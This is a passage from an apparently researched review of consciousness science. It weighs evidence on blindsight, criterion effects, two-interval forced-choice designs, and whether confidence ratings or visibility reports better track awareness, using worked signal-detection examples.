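Phillips answers that one kind of criterion is simpler than two. Patients' reports also change with instructions, response options and perhaps motivation, which are more likely to affect what people say than what they experience. He returned to the dispute in *Bias and blindsight* (2021), a reply to Michel and Lau in the same journal issue. The argument from simplicity is weaker if perceptual criteria are needed elsewhere, and Michel and Lau cite several illusions that seem to require them. In one, sounds change how many flashes people see, and the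 change appears in the data as a shift in their criterion.

Both sides also have to explain why GY's criterion appears unsteady for stationary targets but not for moving ones. Azzopardi and Cowey found that his forced choices about stationary targets were better than his yes-or-no answers predicted, even after allowing for his strict criterion. Phillips suggests that people keep a criterion steady by using traces of earlier stimuli. Patients have few such traces from the blind field, because they rely on their good field in daily life.

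Michel and Lau reply that this should affect moving targets too. They think conscious experience of the relevant feature helps keep the criterion stable, and GY sometimes reported awareness of motion. Phillips could say that patients make more everyday use of motion in the blind field, but Michel and Lau know of no evidence for that. Their own explanation has not been tested directly either.

GY knew that researchers were interested in him because he was supposed to respond without awareness, and Phillips thinks this may have discouraged him from saying he saw anything. Michel and Lau ask why this would have affected his reports of awareness but not his bets. One possible answer is that someone with a faint impression of something he can't describe might sensibly bet money on it and still deny being visually aware of it.

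This dispute affects how we should interpret GY's poor self-evaluation. If Phillips is right, GY's bets poorly reflected information he was conscious of, which counts against the premise of inference (a). If Michel and Lau are right, his self-evaluation was worse where the information was unconscious, as the graded version of inference (b) predicts.

### Feeling without seeing

Patients sometimes say that they felt something happen in the blind field but did not see it. Researchers call this type 2 blindsight, and they call accurate guessing without any reported awareness type 1 blindsight. The same patient can show both kinds on different trials. These labels are unrelated to the distinction between type 1 and type 2 tasks.

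Patients with type 2 blindsight can be both confident and right while denying that they see. In a 1996 experiment by King and colleagues, GY distinguished a stationary grating from an oscillating one in his blind field very accurately and with great confidence. When asked why he was so confident, he said, "I imagined flicker, but I didn't actually see flicker."

The philosopher David Rosenthal thinks that awareness of one's own mental states is a kind of thought, not perception. Morales and Lau's *Confidence Tracks Consciousness* explains that he relies on blindsight patients' denials that they have a normal visual experience. On his view, someone can be confident about a stimulus without consciously perceiving it, so researchers who want to know what people experience should ask them about their experience instead of their confidence.

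Morales and Lau reply that an experience can be abnormal and still be visual. The feeling would presumably go away if patients closed their eyes. Even if the feeling is not visual, patients may be conscious of it and base their confidence on it. Confidence could then still be linked to consciousness, because a conscious feeling would be producing the confidence.

Other philosophers have argued that the experience is visual, or at least could be. Berit Brogaard holds that type 2 blindsight is visual experience without some of its usual features, such as fine detail and the impression of seeing a particular object. Fiona Macpherson finds no good reason to accept the old idea that nobody can visually experience shape or movement without colour. The absence of colour therefore doesn't rule out that patients' experiences are visual.

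Robert Foley, who edited a 2015 collection of papers on type 2 blindsight with Robert Kentridge, argued that the condition is genuinely visual. Kentridge was more doubtful, because the abilities that remain after the injury seem to rely on fragments of visual processing that might not make sense as visual experiences on their own.

Whether the patient is conscious of the evidence or only of its effects matters more for confidence than whether the feeling counts as "visual". GY's imagined flicker may have been a faint experience of the oscillating grating. If so, he was conscious of the evidence, and it would be correct to infer this from his confidence. But his visual system may instead have registered the oscillation unconsciously and produced a feeling that seemed to him like imagination. His confidence would then have been based on a conscious feeling, and inference (b) would be wrong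 about the evidence that produced that feeling.

The same problem arose with familiarity in the letter-string experiments, but people could see those strings. In blindsight, it is unclear whether the patient is conscious of anything except the feeling. His answers and confidence could be identical whether he is conscious of only the feeling or of something else too, so we could not use a higher metacognitive score to tell which is true.

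A feeling can also carry information about one question but not another. Derrien and colleagues describe "blindsense", in which patients accurately report sensing that something is present in the blind field but do no better than chance in forced-choice tests of detection and discrimination. Half of the patients in one group showed this pattern, although researchers still dispute whether blindsense is real. If it is, a patient could have good reason to be confident that something was present but not about what it was. To test whether a feeling explains a patient's confidence, experimenters therefore need to ask about the feeling and the confidence in relation to the same feature of the stimulus.

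Researchers could also look only at trials on which the patient reports no feeling at all. If he were still more confident when right than when wrong, a conscious feeling could not easily explain it. GY's bets in 2011 come closest to such a result, since he reported awareness on only 3 per cent of trials in the blind field and his bets there seem to have tracked his accuracy slightly. But he answered "minus one or minus two" when asked how aware he was, so he may have had feelings that he did not report.

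## If cautious reporting is ruled out, does accuracy without confidence remain?

GY may have had faint feelings that he did not report, and healthy people who call a masked digit "unseen" may have glimpsed part of it. In both cases, the person decides how much evidence it takes to say "yes". Some researchers therefore ask people to compare two displays or two answers instead of asking whether they saw the stimulus.

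### What an "unseen" target can leave behind

Suppose that evidence averages 0 for blank displays and 1 for targets, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. An observer says "seen" only when the evidence is above 2. She says "seen" for 16 per cent of the targets and 2 per cent of the blanks, so an experimenter who keeps only her "unseen" trials keeps 84 per cent of the targets.

The experimenter then pairs each of these targets with a blank that the observer also called "unseen", and asks her which display looked more as if it contained something. If she picks the one with more evidence, she will be right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if the experimenter had used all the trials. Removing the "seen" trials therefore only slightly reduces her ability to tell targets from blanks.

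She only has to pick the larger of two numbers, so her threshold of 2 does not affect her choice. Psychologists therefore regard a forced choice between two intervals as largely free of the criterion problem.

### Betting on one of two answers

In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, Peters and Lau used this kind of comparison to measure confidence. They thought earlier experiments, including those by Charles and colleagues and by Jachs and colleagues, had not resolved the criterion problem.

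Peters and Lau showed nine people two brief sequences of masks on each trial. One sequence hid a grating tilted to the left or right, and the other had blank frames in its place. People had to report a tilt for both sequences and bet on the answer they felt surer about. In the first experiment, Peters and Lau told them that both sequences contained a grating and asked for the bet before the two answers. Each person completed 2,600 trials, with contrasts chosen so that accuracy ranged from chance to nearly perfect.

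Any answer about a blank is a guess, because there is no grating to judge. If someone gets the tilt of the gratings right more than half the time but bets on them no more often than on the blanks, then judging a grating apparently feels the same to her as judging a blank. Peters and Lau call this pattern performance without awareness.

None of the nine people showed accuracy without confidence. As soon as they could judge the tilt better than chance, they could also bet better than chance. Three of them took part in a second experiment, in which they knew that one interval was blank, placed their bets last and received feedback on them. The results were very similar.

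People's bets were still less accurate than their answers. At a contrast where they got 75 per cent of the tilts right, they bet on the grating only 69 per cent of the time. An ideal observer would also show a gap, so it need not be a sign of partial unawareness.

Suppose that the evidence about tilt in each interval is a single number, negative for left and positive for right, with a standard deviation of 1. If the observer judges the tilt of gratings correctly 75 per cent of the time, the number averages -0.67 for left-tilted gratings, 0.67 for right-tilted gratings and 0 for blanks. Her best strategy is to bet on the interval whose number is further from zero. That interval will contain the grating only 57 per cent of the time, because noise often gives the blank the more extreme number. Noise in both intervals affects her bet, while only the noise in the grating's interval affects her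 answer about its tilt.

Peters and Lau's ideal observer has separate evidence for left and right tilts, so it can also use the total amount of evidence in each interval. Its bets fell short of its accuracy by about as much as people's did. Peters and Lau then added noise to the model's bets, to imitate an observer whose confidence doesn't reflect all the information behind her answers. This made the model fit slightly worse. The variance it explained fell from 56.5 to 53.9 per cent at the highest level of noise, though three of the 12 data sets fitted slightly better with some noise than with none. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large gap between accuracy and confidence for masked gratings, but a small gap remains possible.

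Peters and Lau also surveyed 87 people, recruited through social media and the newsletter of a scientific society for the study of consciousness. Eighty-nine per cent believed that people can identify some stimuli that they do not consciously see. Only 36 per cent of those believers thought anyone had demonstrated this unequivocally. Respondents who had published on the subject gave similar answers. The survey was informal and the respondents volunteered, so the exact percentages matter little, but many believers evidently found the published demonstrations unconvincing.

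### What the definition settles in advance

Peters and Lau conclude that people who can discriminate a stimulus better than chance are probably conscious of it. This conclusion depends on their definition of awareness, which includes even a non-visual hunch if it helps people distinguish their answers about a target from answers given when there was no target. Peters and Lau regard this definition as a matter of terminology.

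However, the definition assumes an answer to whether inference (b), from well-founded confidence to conscious information, is sound. Someone might have no experience of the gratings but get a vague sense from her visual system that her second answer is the better one, and bet successfully on that basis. She would be a counterexample to inference (b). But the definition counts successful betting as awareness, so it classes her as aware of the grating. Under this definition, no pattern of bets could be evidence for or against the inference.

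An experiment can still test whether people are ever accurate while betting at chance. Peters and Lau found that, with masked gratings, people are not, and this result does not depend on how anyone defines awareness.

In a control study, Peters and Lau asked three people which interval looked more visible, rather than which answer they trusted more. They too chose the interval with the grating more often than chance as soon as they could judge its tilt. This makes it less likely that the original bets came from non-visual hunches. But the philosophers Berger and Mylopoulos replied in 2019 that people might mistake a hunch for seeing, or infer from the hunch that they must have seen something.

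Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, finds this explanation needlessly complicated. It requires an unconscious visual signal, a hunch that the signal causes, and a tendency to mistake the hunch for sight. He prefers to assume that a single conscious signal produces the answers, the bets and the visibility judgements. People may hesitate to say that they saw a faint stimulus because they are cautious. In his view, researchers should presume that perception is conscious until there is convincing evidence otherwise.

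Simplicity is a good reason to prefer one signal to several, but a single signal could be unconscious. Phillips needs a further reason to think the signal is conscious, and he finds one in tasks where people say whether a target was present. They have to choose their own criterion for saying "yes", so he thinks their answers reflect how things seem to them.

That reason doesn't apply to the two-interval task, which was designed so that people would not need a criterion. GY did far better in forced-choice tasks than in yes-or-no tasks. If success in a forced-choice task is enough for awareness, he was aware of targets that he denied seeing. Phillips accepts that conclusion, but anyone who believes that GY's vision was unconscious has to reject that test of awareness.

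### Confidence or detection?

Phillips also doubts that the bets measured confidence. People could have ignored their own decisions and bet on whichever interval seemed to contain something. In the first experiment, they placed the bet before giving the answers it was meant to rate. Peters and Lau also scored guesses about blanks as correct half the time, so the two answers were often both right or both wrong.

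Peters and Lau had considered this possibility. They pointed out that people judged the tilt less accurately on trials where they bet on the blank, as expected if the bets expressed confidence. Phillips replies that people who were only detecting the grating would show the same pattern, because a grating that is too weak to detect is also hard to identify. If so, the experiment repeats an old finding that people who can identify a faint stimulus can generally detect it too. He concludes that the experiment gives no new reason to doubt unconscious perception, although he doubts it on other grounds.

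The earlier calculation gives his objection some support. Someone who based their bets only on how strongly the evidence favoured one tilt over the other would have chosen the grating 57 per cent of the time, but people chose it 69 per cent of the time. They probably also used the total amount of evidence, which indicates whether anything was there. But Peters and Lau's ideal observer also uses the total, to estimate how likely its answer about the tilt is to be correct, so the bets fit either interpretation.

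### Pulses to the visual cortex

*Transcranial magnetic stimulation to visual cortex induces suboptimal introspection* (Peters, Fesi and colleagues, 2017) combined the two-interval design with magnetic stimulation. Fourteen people judged the tilt of a small bar in each of two intervals. In one interval, a magnetic pulse reached the visual cortex about a tenth of a second after the bar appeared. People then said which bar was more visible. The experimenters did not ask about confidence, although they treated visibility and confidence judgements as equivalent in their model.

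The pulses lowered d′ by 1.11 on average. Someone who knew how much noise the pulses added would have discounted what she seemed to see in the interval with the pulse. But when both intervals were empty, people chose the one with the pulse 61 per cent of the time. A model of an observer who knows about the added noise predicted 43 per cent, and a model of one who is "metacognitively blind" to it predicted 58 per cent.

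Variance neglect would produce this effect. Suppose the pulse raises the standard deviation of the evidence from 1 to 1.5, and the observer treats both intervals alike. Even with nothing on the screen, the interval with the pulse will produce the more extreme value 63 per cent of the time.

Peters and colleagues tested whether people might have chosen the interval just because they felt the pulse. In a pilot group of 13 people, the coil did not stay precisely over the target area. At two of the three pulse timings, the pulses did not impair performance, and people had no reliable preference for the interval with the pulse. The pulses might also have made people see brief flashes of light, which they mistook for bars. The experimenters think this happened rarely, because they set the strength of the pulses by how well the pulses suppressed vision, but the experiment did not rule it out.

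When both intervals contained a bar and people judged the two equally well, they chose the one with the pulse 52 per cent of the time, a preference that was only just significant (p = 0.046). That rate lies between the two models' predictions and does not differ reliably from either, but the model that assumes no knowledge of the noise fitted the data better overall.

The experiment was meant to imitate blindsight, but participants were not accurate about bars that seemed invisible to them. Their accuracy dropped more than their impression of seeing did. The result shows that visibility judgements can be poor even without the criterion problem, but it isn't a case of accuracy without awareness. Peters and colleagues suggest that people judge their perception by the amount of noise they have come to expect, and misjudge it when the noise suddenly changes. Ko and Lau use the same idea to explain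 blindsight, but in their account the brain expects stronger signals than it now receives.

### Seeing the lines but not the offset

People can notice that a grating was present without noticing its tilt. In the design with a blank interval, they could therefore bet successfully even if they were unaware of the tilt they had to judge. Rajananda and colleagues raised this problem in 2020 and showed a face in each interval, one emotional and one neutral. They still found no sign that people could identify emotions without awareness.

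*Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets* (Amerio, Michel and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler image, two vertical lines, one above the other. In one interval the upper line was slightly to the left or right of the lower one, and in the other the lines were aligned. People said which way the lines were offset in each interval, then which interval had the more visible offset.

The experimenters made the offset hard to see in two ways. In some blocks, a mask followed the lines after a gap of 16.7 to 100 milliseconds. In others, there was no mask, but a tachistoscope showed the lines for only 1 to 3 milliseconds. After exclusions, the masked condition had nine people and the unmasked condition had 11.

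With a mask, people judged the direction of the offset better than chance at every gap. At gaps of 33.3 milliseconds or more, they could also pick the interval that contained the offset. At the shortest gap they picked it 50.8 per cent of the time, but the data were too weak to show whether they were performing at chance.

The unmasked lines gave a clearer result. At the two shortest durations, 0.98 and 1.15 milliseconds, perception was unconscious by the study's main test, because people judged the direction better than chance but the evidence favoured the hypothesis that they could not choose the right interval.

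The results failed two stricter tests that Amerio and colleagues had also set. At 1.15 milliseconds, for example, people got the direction right 62 per cent of the time when they chose the interval with the offset, but 53 per cent when they chose the other. Their visibility judgements were related to their accuracy, even though they couldn't pick the right interval overall. The paper reports indications of unconscious perception but no conclusive evidence.

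An observer with full access to her evidence would behave similarly. The model with a single number per interval suits this task well, because the two intervals differ only in offset. The table compares people's choices with those of an ideal observer who judges direction equally well.

| | Direction correct | People chose the interval with the offset | Ideal observer would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
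| **Mask after 16.7 ms** | 58% | 50.8% | 50.6% |
| **Mask after 33.3 ms** | about 65% | 53.9% | about 52% |
| **No mask, 0.98 ms** | 55% | 46.8% | 50.3% |
| **No mask, 1.15 ms** | about 57% | 47.9% | about 51% |

When accuracy is this low, the numbers for the two intervals are almost equally likely to be extreme, so even the ideal observer chooses between them at close to chance. At 1.15 milliseconds, she would also get the direction right about 60 per cent of the time when she chose the interval with the offset and 54 per cent when she didn't, which is close to the figures for real people. Most of the pattern that looks like unconscious perception can therefore be explained without hidden information.

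The unmasked scores below 50 per cent are harder to explain. At 0.98 milliseconds, the average was more than three standard errors below chance, which we wouldn't expect whether or not people were aware of the offset. People also favoured the first interval at this duration. They were right 58 per cent of the time when the offset came first and 36 per cent when it came second, so a forced choice between intervals can be biased.

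Amerio and colleagues built seven ideal-observer models and compared them with people, testing each model with and without extra noise in the choice of interval. The noisy versions predicted new data slightly better, but the advantage was negligible for the models that fitted best. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, five of the seven models did better without the noise. The estimated noise was higher in the hardest conditions than in the easiest, which the researchers take as a sign that people did not have full access to the evidence.

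### The gist of a stream of images

People can often tell what a group of objects is like on average, or which kind is most common, without examining each one. Psychologists call this ensemble perception. In *Characterising the Role of Awareness in Ensemble Perception*, Elosegi, Mei and Soto (2024) report two experiments, with 15 people in each, in which people did this without awareness of the features that defined the ensemble. According to their model of the decisions, awareness lagged well behind categorisation of the images.

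Elosegi, Soto and colleagues followed this in 2025 with *Ensemble Blindsight*, in which observers decided whether a set of images contained more living or non-living things. In the first experiment, they also had to choose which of two intervals contained the features relevant to that decision. They could identify the more common category even when their detection of the features was at chance. Observers might have done badly at detection only because comparing two intervals is difficult, so a second experiment used a single interval. It found the same result.

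This is the strongest positive result from a method designed to avoid the criterion problem. Amerio and colleagues suggest that people may extract an ensemble's main category during the first rapid pass of visual processing, which many researchers believe is unconscious. This might explain why ensembles produced a positive result when faces did not.

Chance-level detection is much stronger evidence of unawareness if people's category judgements were highly accurate. In the single-number model, an ideal observer who judged the category correctly 60 per cent of the time would choose the right interval only 51 per cent of the time. With 90 per cent accuracy, she would choose it 70 per cent of the time. The same difficulty arises with a single interval. With 60 per cent accuracy, an observer who reported the features whenever her evidence was more than 1 away from zero would do so on 33 per cent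 of trials with the features and 32 per cent of trials without them.

The real tasks may offer other clues to which interval contained the features, and an ideal observer could use those too. *Ensemble Blindsight* includes a comparison with a Bayesian ideal observer, which is the right kind of check. But the detection task asked people which interval contained the features, not how sure they were of the category. It can show accuracy without detection, though showing accuracy without confidence requires a separate test in which people bet on their answers.

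### Confident denials and silent brain scans

Another way to deal with cautious reporting is to consider only people who are sure they saw nothing. In 2025, Makaela Nartker, Chaz Firestone, Howard Egeth and Ian Phillips reported on people who failed to notice an unexpected object while busy with another task. Even those who confidently denied noticing it showed above-chance sensitivity to the object when questioned about it.

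These people were confident and wrong about whether they had noticed anything, yet they had information about the object. But a confident denial can come from a strict criterion. If the observer who says "seen" only when the evidence is above 2 is sure of her denial whenever it is below 1, she will confidently deny half of the targets. If the experimenter pairs those targets with blanks that she also confidently denied, she can still pick the target 69 per cent of the time.

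The confidence judgements in this experiment were also about the denial, not the later answers. The result does not show whether people could tell which of those answers were right, so the experiment does not test unconscious metacognition.

Brain-imaging studies of unconscious processing often rely on showing that people do no better than chance on a test of awareness while their brain activity still responds to the stimulus. A 2025 reanalysis of 16 functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) studies found that researchers had not directly compared the sensitivity of the two measures.

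Without that comparison, a difference in the amount of data can look like a difference between awareness and processing. For example, people's answers on the awareness test and a computer's readings of their brain activity might both be right 52 per cent of the time. The standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 answers, but 0.8 points with 4,000 readings, so usually only the brain measure will show a significant effect. A researcher who looked only at significance would conclude that the brain had processed something people were unaware of, although both measures were equally sensitive.

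## Is it better to ask people how sure they are or what they saw?

Comparing two displays avoids the criterion problem, but it cannot sort single trials into seen and unseen. Most experimenters therefore still ask for a rating after every trial, either a confidence judgement ("How sure are you that your answer was right?") or a visibility report ("How clearly did you see it?"). Experiments that used both have produced conflicting results about which predicts accuracy better.

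### A scale that participants devised

The best-known scale for visibility reports, the Perceptual Awareness Scale, came from participants in an experiment. In 2004 Ramsøy and Overgaard briefly showed five people stimuli and asked them to make up their own scale for describing what they experienced. All five settled on four steps: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image and an absolutely clear image.

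In *Measuring consciousness*, Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues (2010) compared the Perceptual Awareness Scale with confidence ratings and bets of imaginary money. Thirty-six people tried to identify a circle, square, diamond or triangle that appeared for 16 to 192 milliseconds before a mask. Each person used only one of the three four-point scales, with 12 people per scale.

People who chose the lowest step on the awareness scale, "no experience", were right 27.9 per cent of the time, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Those who chose "not confident at all" on the confidence scale were right 36.6 per cent of the time, and those who placed the smallest bet were right 42.0 per cent of the time. The awareness scale also predicted accuracy better overall. Each step up the scale multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 6.3, compared with 3.8 for confidence.

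Sandberg and colleagues concluded that the awareness scale misses less conscious perception than the other measures. They thought people in the confidence group sometimes saw a little of the shape but were unwilling to claim any confidence in their answer.

The groups also differed in how often they used the lowest rating. The published test statistics imply that they used it on about 23 per cent of trials for awareness, 30 per cent for confidence and 37 per cent for bets. Suppose that all the groups saw equally well, and that the confidence group gave its lowest rating to every kind of trial that the awareness group did, plus some others. Those extra trials would make up about a fifth of the confidence group's lowest ratings. People must have been right on about two-thirds of the extra trials to bring the group's average accuracy at the lowest rating up to 36.6 per cent.

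That is far above chance, so people had good information about the shape on those trials. The question is whether they were conscious of it.

### Seeing a flash and seeing a square

Dienes and Seth (2010), in *Measuring any conscious content versus measuring the relevant conscious content*, accept that the awareness scale predicts accuracy well but deny that this makes it a better measure of the relevant awareness. Someone whose visual system registers a square may be aware only of "a flash of something". She can truthfully report that she had a glimpse and that she is guessing the shape.

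On this view, people rate some trials above the lowest category of the awareness scale because they saw something, even if they perceived the shape unconsciously. Accuracy would still rise with the rating, because a stimulus strong enough to be seen as a flash probably also gives the visual system more information about its shape.

In a 2005 experiment, Perrig and Eckstein joined the top half of a written word to its own mirror image and displayed the result for three-quarters of a second. Some people noticed only odd shapes, yet the hidden words influenced how they later completed the beginnings of words. These people could have given the display the highest visibility rating without having consciously seen a word.

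Timmermans, Sandberg and colleagues (2010), in *Partial awareness distinguishes between measuring conscious perception and conscious content*, reply that a person who knew no English would see the mirrored word just as clearly, although it would not influence her. They distinguish what people visually experience, which may be only part of a stimulus, from what people take the stimulus to be. Someone might glimpse a fragment of a square and answer correctly because of it, even if she never identifies the square and doesn't trust the fragment. Her confidence rating would not reflect something she consciously saw.

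Dienes and Seth admit that this can happen but think it unlikely with such simple shapes. Anyone who notices a straight line can rule out a circle, so they should have some confidence. The estimate of two-thirds correct gives their view a little support. Someone who noticed a corner could rule out only the circle, and would be right a third of the time by guessing among the other three shapes. People who were right twice as often must have had more information, and if they were conscious of it, it is odd that they felt no confidence. But the estimate compares different groups of 12 people, so it isn't conclusive.

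One remedy is to ask people how aware they were of the feature they have to judge. Koivisto and Neuvonen (2020), in *Masked blindsight in normal observers*, had people identify the colour and orientation of each stimulus and rate their awareness of each feature. When people reported no awareness of either feature, they still identified both better than chance. They identified one feature better than chance even on trials where they got the other wrong.

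Awareness of an irrelevant flash cannot explain this result, because the ratings and the answers were about the same features. But the result depended on the kind of mask. The criterion problem also remains, because a person who reports "no awareness of the colour" may have had an impression of it that was too faint to report.

Michel prefers confidence ratings for a similar reason. A general visibility report combines colour, brightness, shape and everything else into one number, and each person decides how much weight to give each feature. Confidence in a judgement about one feature should depend mostly on that feature, since seeing a colour is no reason to be surer about orientation. He allows that people may still take a striking colour as a sign that they probably saw the orientation well too.

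### Both ratings on every trial

Rausch and Zehetleitner collected visibility and confidence ratings from the same people, which avoided comparing different groups. Twenty people judged whether a faint grating was horizontal or vertical. It appeared for 200 milliseconds without a mask, at one of six contrasts, including zero. They then used a joystick to rate how clearly they had seen the grating and how confident they were in their answer. Half of them rated visibility first, and the rest rated confidence first.

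The table compares the two ratings. People's average d′ was 1.1, for comparison with the meta-d′ figures. The link with contrast is a correlation that would be 1 if people always gave higher ratings to higher-contrast gratings.

| | Visibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Average meta-d′** | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| **Meta-d′ at 3.9% contrast, where d′ was 0.88** | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| **Link with contrast, correct answers** | 0.68 | 0.72 |
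| **Link with contrast, errors** | 0.20 | 0.05 |

When people judged the orientation of gratings at 3.9 per cent contrast, their confidence reflected much of the information behind their answers, but their visibility reports barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When they got the orientation wrong, they still tended to report seeing high-contrast gratings more clearly, but were hardly any more confident in their answers.

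Confidence and visibility judgements therefore seem to use different mixtures of information. A person who misjudges the orientation of a high-contrast grating may still see a conspicuous patch, which is relevant to how clearly she saw the grating. Confidence seems to depend more on the evidence for one orientation over the other. Michel reports that Rausch and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2021, when they found that visibility judgements relied more than confidence judgements on features irrelevant to the decision.

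Better prediction of accuracy doesn't make confidence a better measure of experience. For visibility, people reported how clearly they saw the grating, and an honest report need not reveal whether they got the orientation right. The experiment also gave confidence an advantage, because people saw the word "error" after each mistake and could learn when they had been too sure, but got no feedback on their visibility reports.

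People were often fairly confident after reporting low visibility, but they almost never reported high visibility with low confidence. When confidence was in the bottom quarter of the scale, visibility was also in the bottom quarter on 96 per cent of trials. When visibility was in the bottom quarter, confidence was as well on only 62 per cent of trials.

Rausch and Zehetleitner found that unconscious information did not explain well why people's confidence ratings were higher than their visibility ratings. If it did, the gap should have been largest at middling contrasts, where signals would be strong enough to inform confidence but often too weak to produce an experience. The gap did not follow that pattern. At the highest contrast, people were right 98 per cent of the time, and their ratings averaged 92 per cent of the scale for confidence and 73 per cent for visibility. They could evidently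 see those gratings, but the gratings were faint, and someone can be certain which way a faint grating runs without calling it clear.

In Sandberg's experiment, the awareness scale had predicted accuracy better than confidence did. One reason for the conflict may be that the scale measures more than visual experience. Participants in its inventors' study described the second step as a feeling that something had been shown, without any sense of what it was. Rausch and Zehetleitner suggest that a scale covering both visual experience and such feelings could predict accuracy better than either alone. The order of questions matters too. In an experiment with masked faces, confidence was the better predictor when people gave their rating before identifying the face, and the awareness scale was better when they gave it afterwards.

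### Rosenthal's case for direct reports

Blindsight is only part of Rosenthal's case for asking people about their experience. In *Consciousness and confidence*, Rosenthal (2019) also holds that consciousness is theoretically tied to what people can report, but not to how confident they are. He doubts that confidence ratings are more precise than reports of experience. To use the ratings to detect awareness, people must distinguish no confidence from very little, and he sees no reason why that should be easier than distinguishing no awareness from very little.

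One of his examples is peripheral vision. People can have a distinct experience of seeing something there without being confident about what it is. Morales and Lau agree, but reply that whether something is there and what it is are separate questions. A person may be unsure whether she is seeing a cat or a bag but quite sure that she is seeing something. Her confidence matches her experience when the experimenter asks how sure she is that something is there.

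Their case for confidence starts with its clear definition. Confidence is a person's estimate of the probability that her answer is correct, so a 70 per cent rating means the same in a memory test as in a vision test. "A brief glimpse" has no fixed meaning, because one person may use it for any impression at all and another only for an impression of tilted stripes. Experimenters can also give people feedback on their confidence and train them to judge their own accuracy better.

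These advantages help researchers study self-evaluation, but they are less useful for studying experience, because the feedback is about the decision and not what the person saw. Training may even make confidence a worse guide to experience if people learn to use cues unrelated to how things look.

Morales and Lau describe people who know that 70 per cent of the stimuli are of type A, and who could be confident in answering "A" with their eyes closed. Suppose one of them answers "A" on a random half of the trials and "B" on the rest, and is confident only when she answers "A". She is right on 50 per cent of all trials, which is chance, but on 70 per cent of her confident answers and 30 per cent of the others. Her confidence tracks her accuracy although she has seen nothing. Scoring the "A" and "B" answers separately would expose this, because her confidence never varies within either kind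 of answer. Morales and Lau recommend visibility reports when experimenters can't rule out this sort of prior knowledge.

They argue that the choice makes little practical difference elsewhere. Peters and Lau found the same pattern in their two-interval task whether they asked about confidence or visibility. In other experiments, people gave higher confidence and visibility ratings when slow brain rhythms were weaker just before the stimulus. In an earlier study by Zehetleitner and Rausch, the two ratings were closely associated.

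Some of the association between confidence and visibility ratings is inevitable, because almost any two sensible ratings will rise together if an experiment includes both invisible and obvious stimuli. The ratings differ most when the answers are wrong or the stimuli are weak, and researchers looking for unconscious perception are mainly interested in weak stimuli.

Anyone testing for unconscious metacognition needs visibility reports in any case, because she cannot use the same confidence ratings as her test of awareness.

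### Do seeing and confidence look different in the brain?

Rosenthal also appeals to magnetic brain recordings by Li and colleagues (2014), which Morales and Lau examine in detail. People reported which way each grating tilted, whether they had seen it, and how confident they were in their answer about seeing it. The recordings showed widespread activity related to reports of seeing, strongest between half a second and one and a half seconds after the grating disappeared. Activity related to confidence peaked at half a second and soon faded. Rosenthal concludes that awareness and confidence probably reflect partly different processes.

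Morales and Lau object that the third question was unusual. Experimenters normally ask people how sure they are about the stimulus, but these participants rated their confidence in their own visibility report, so the result may not apply to ordinary confidence ratings.

They also object that people judged the tilt more accurately on "seen" trials, so the difference in brain activity may reflect stronger visual signals as well as awareness. Looking only at correct answers doesn't solve this. Suppose people are right on 90 of 100 seen trials and 60 of 100 unseen ones, and that every answer is either known or a coin toss. Ten of the 90 correct answers on seen trials would be lucky guesses, compared with 40 of the 60 on unseen trials.

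Both objections weaken Rosenthal's argument, but neither shows that the processes are the same. To argue that they are, Morales and Lau cite studies that link both kinds of rating to the prefrontal cortex. This evidence has a similar weakness. Mazor, Dijkstra and Fleming point out in *Dissociating the Neural Correlates of Subjective Visibility from Those of Decision Confidence* that people are usually more confident when they report a stimulus than when they report none. Frontal activity that accompanies reports of seeing could therefore reflect visibility, confidence or both.

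Morales and Lau add that confidence can be used as a proxy for awareness even if the two depend on different processes. That is reasonable where confidence and awareness ratings agree, but an experimenter has to collect both to find out whether they do.

### Words that people say they did not see

Some researchers distrust both kinds of rating and count people as unaware only if their forced choices are no more accurate than chance. In *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024) argue that this test is too strict and that graded visibility reports are better.

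An animal's name, called the prime, appeared for 58 milliseconds between two masks. On most trials, a clearly visible second name followed, and 40 Hebrew speakers decided whether that animal was larger or smaller than a shoebox. On a fifth of the trials, a row of Ws replaced the second name as a cue to judge the first animal's size instead. After either task, people rated the prime's visibility from 0 (nothing) to 3 (a word they could name). The primes were "liminal", meaning people sometimes saw them and sometimes did not, although the display time never changed.

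When people had to judge primes they rated 0, they were right 58.0 per cent of the time, with chance at 50. Micher and colleagues tested whether people had seen some of these primes by measuring how the primes affected responses to the second name. Primes rated 3 sped up responses by nearly 30 milliseconds when both animals called for the same answer, on fast and slow trials alike. Primes rated 0 had an effect of 10 milliseconds on the faster half of trials and none on the slower half. Micher and colleagues infer that people had little or no conscious perception of the primes they rated 0, and that unconscious processing produced the 58 per cent.

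A calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose people saw a quarter of the primes they rated 0 as clearly as the primes they rated 3, and the other primes they rated 0 had no effect. Accuracy would be 58 per cent, as observed, but the primes would speed up responses by about 7 milliseconds on both fast and slow trials. The primes had no effect on slow trials, which counts against this explanation.

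Some primes rated 0 could still have been faintly glimpsed. A rating of 1 meant a glimpse or at most one letter. People correctly judged 56.6 per cent of the primes they rated 1, but these primes had no reliable effect on fast or slow responses. If some primes rated 0 were glimpsed in the same way, they could have raised accuracy without affecting slow responses. They would not explain the 10-millisecond effect on fast trials, so some of the evidence for unconscious processing would remain. Micher and colleagues suspect that people often chose 1 because they had blinked or lost concentration, in which case these trials are weak evidence about glimpses.

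Extreme caution is unlikely to explain the ratings. People gave a rating above 0 on 15 per cent of trials without a prime, whereas in the digit experiments people said "seen" on only 3 or 4 per cent of blanks. But the argument also assumes that a rating of 0 meant the same in both tasks, and people gave that rating on 46 per cent of trials when judging the second name and 34 per cent when judging the prime. Micher and colleagues suggest that the row of Ws drew attention back to the prime and made people more likely to become aware of it.

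If their interpretation is right, a person can do better than chance in a forced choice without being aware of the stimulus, so requiring chance accuracy will exclude some unconscious perception. The study collected no confidence ratings, so it can't show whether visibility reports are better. Adding confidence ratings on the trials where people judged the prime would be a useful test. If people were surer when they were right than when they were wrong about primes they rated 0, and such primes still affected only fast responses, that would be better evidence of unconscious metacognition than the digit experiments provided.

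## What must be true for a metacognitive score to indicate awareness?

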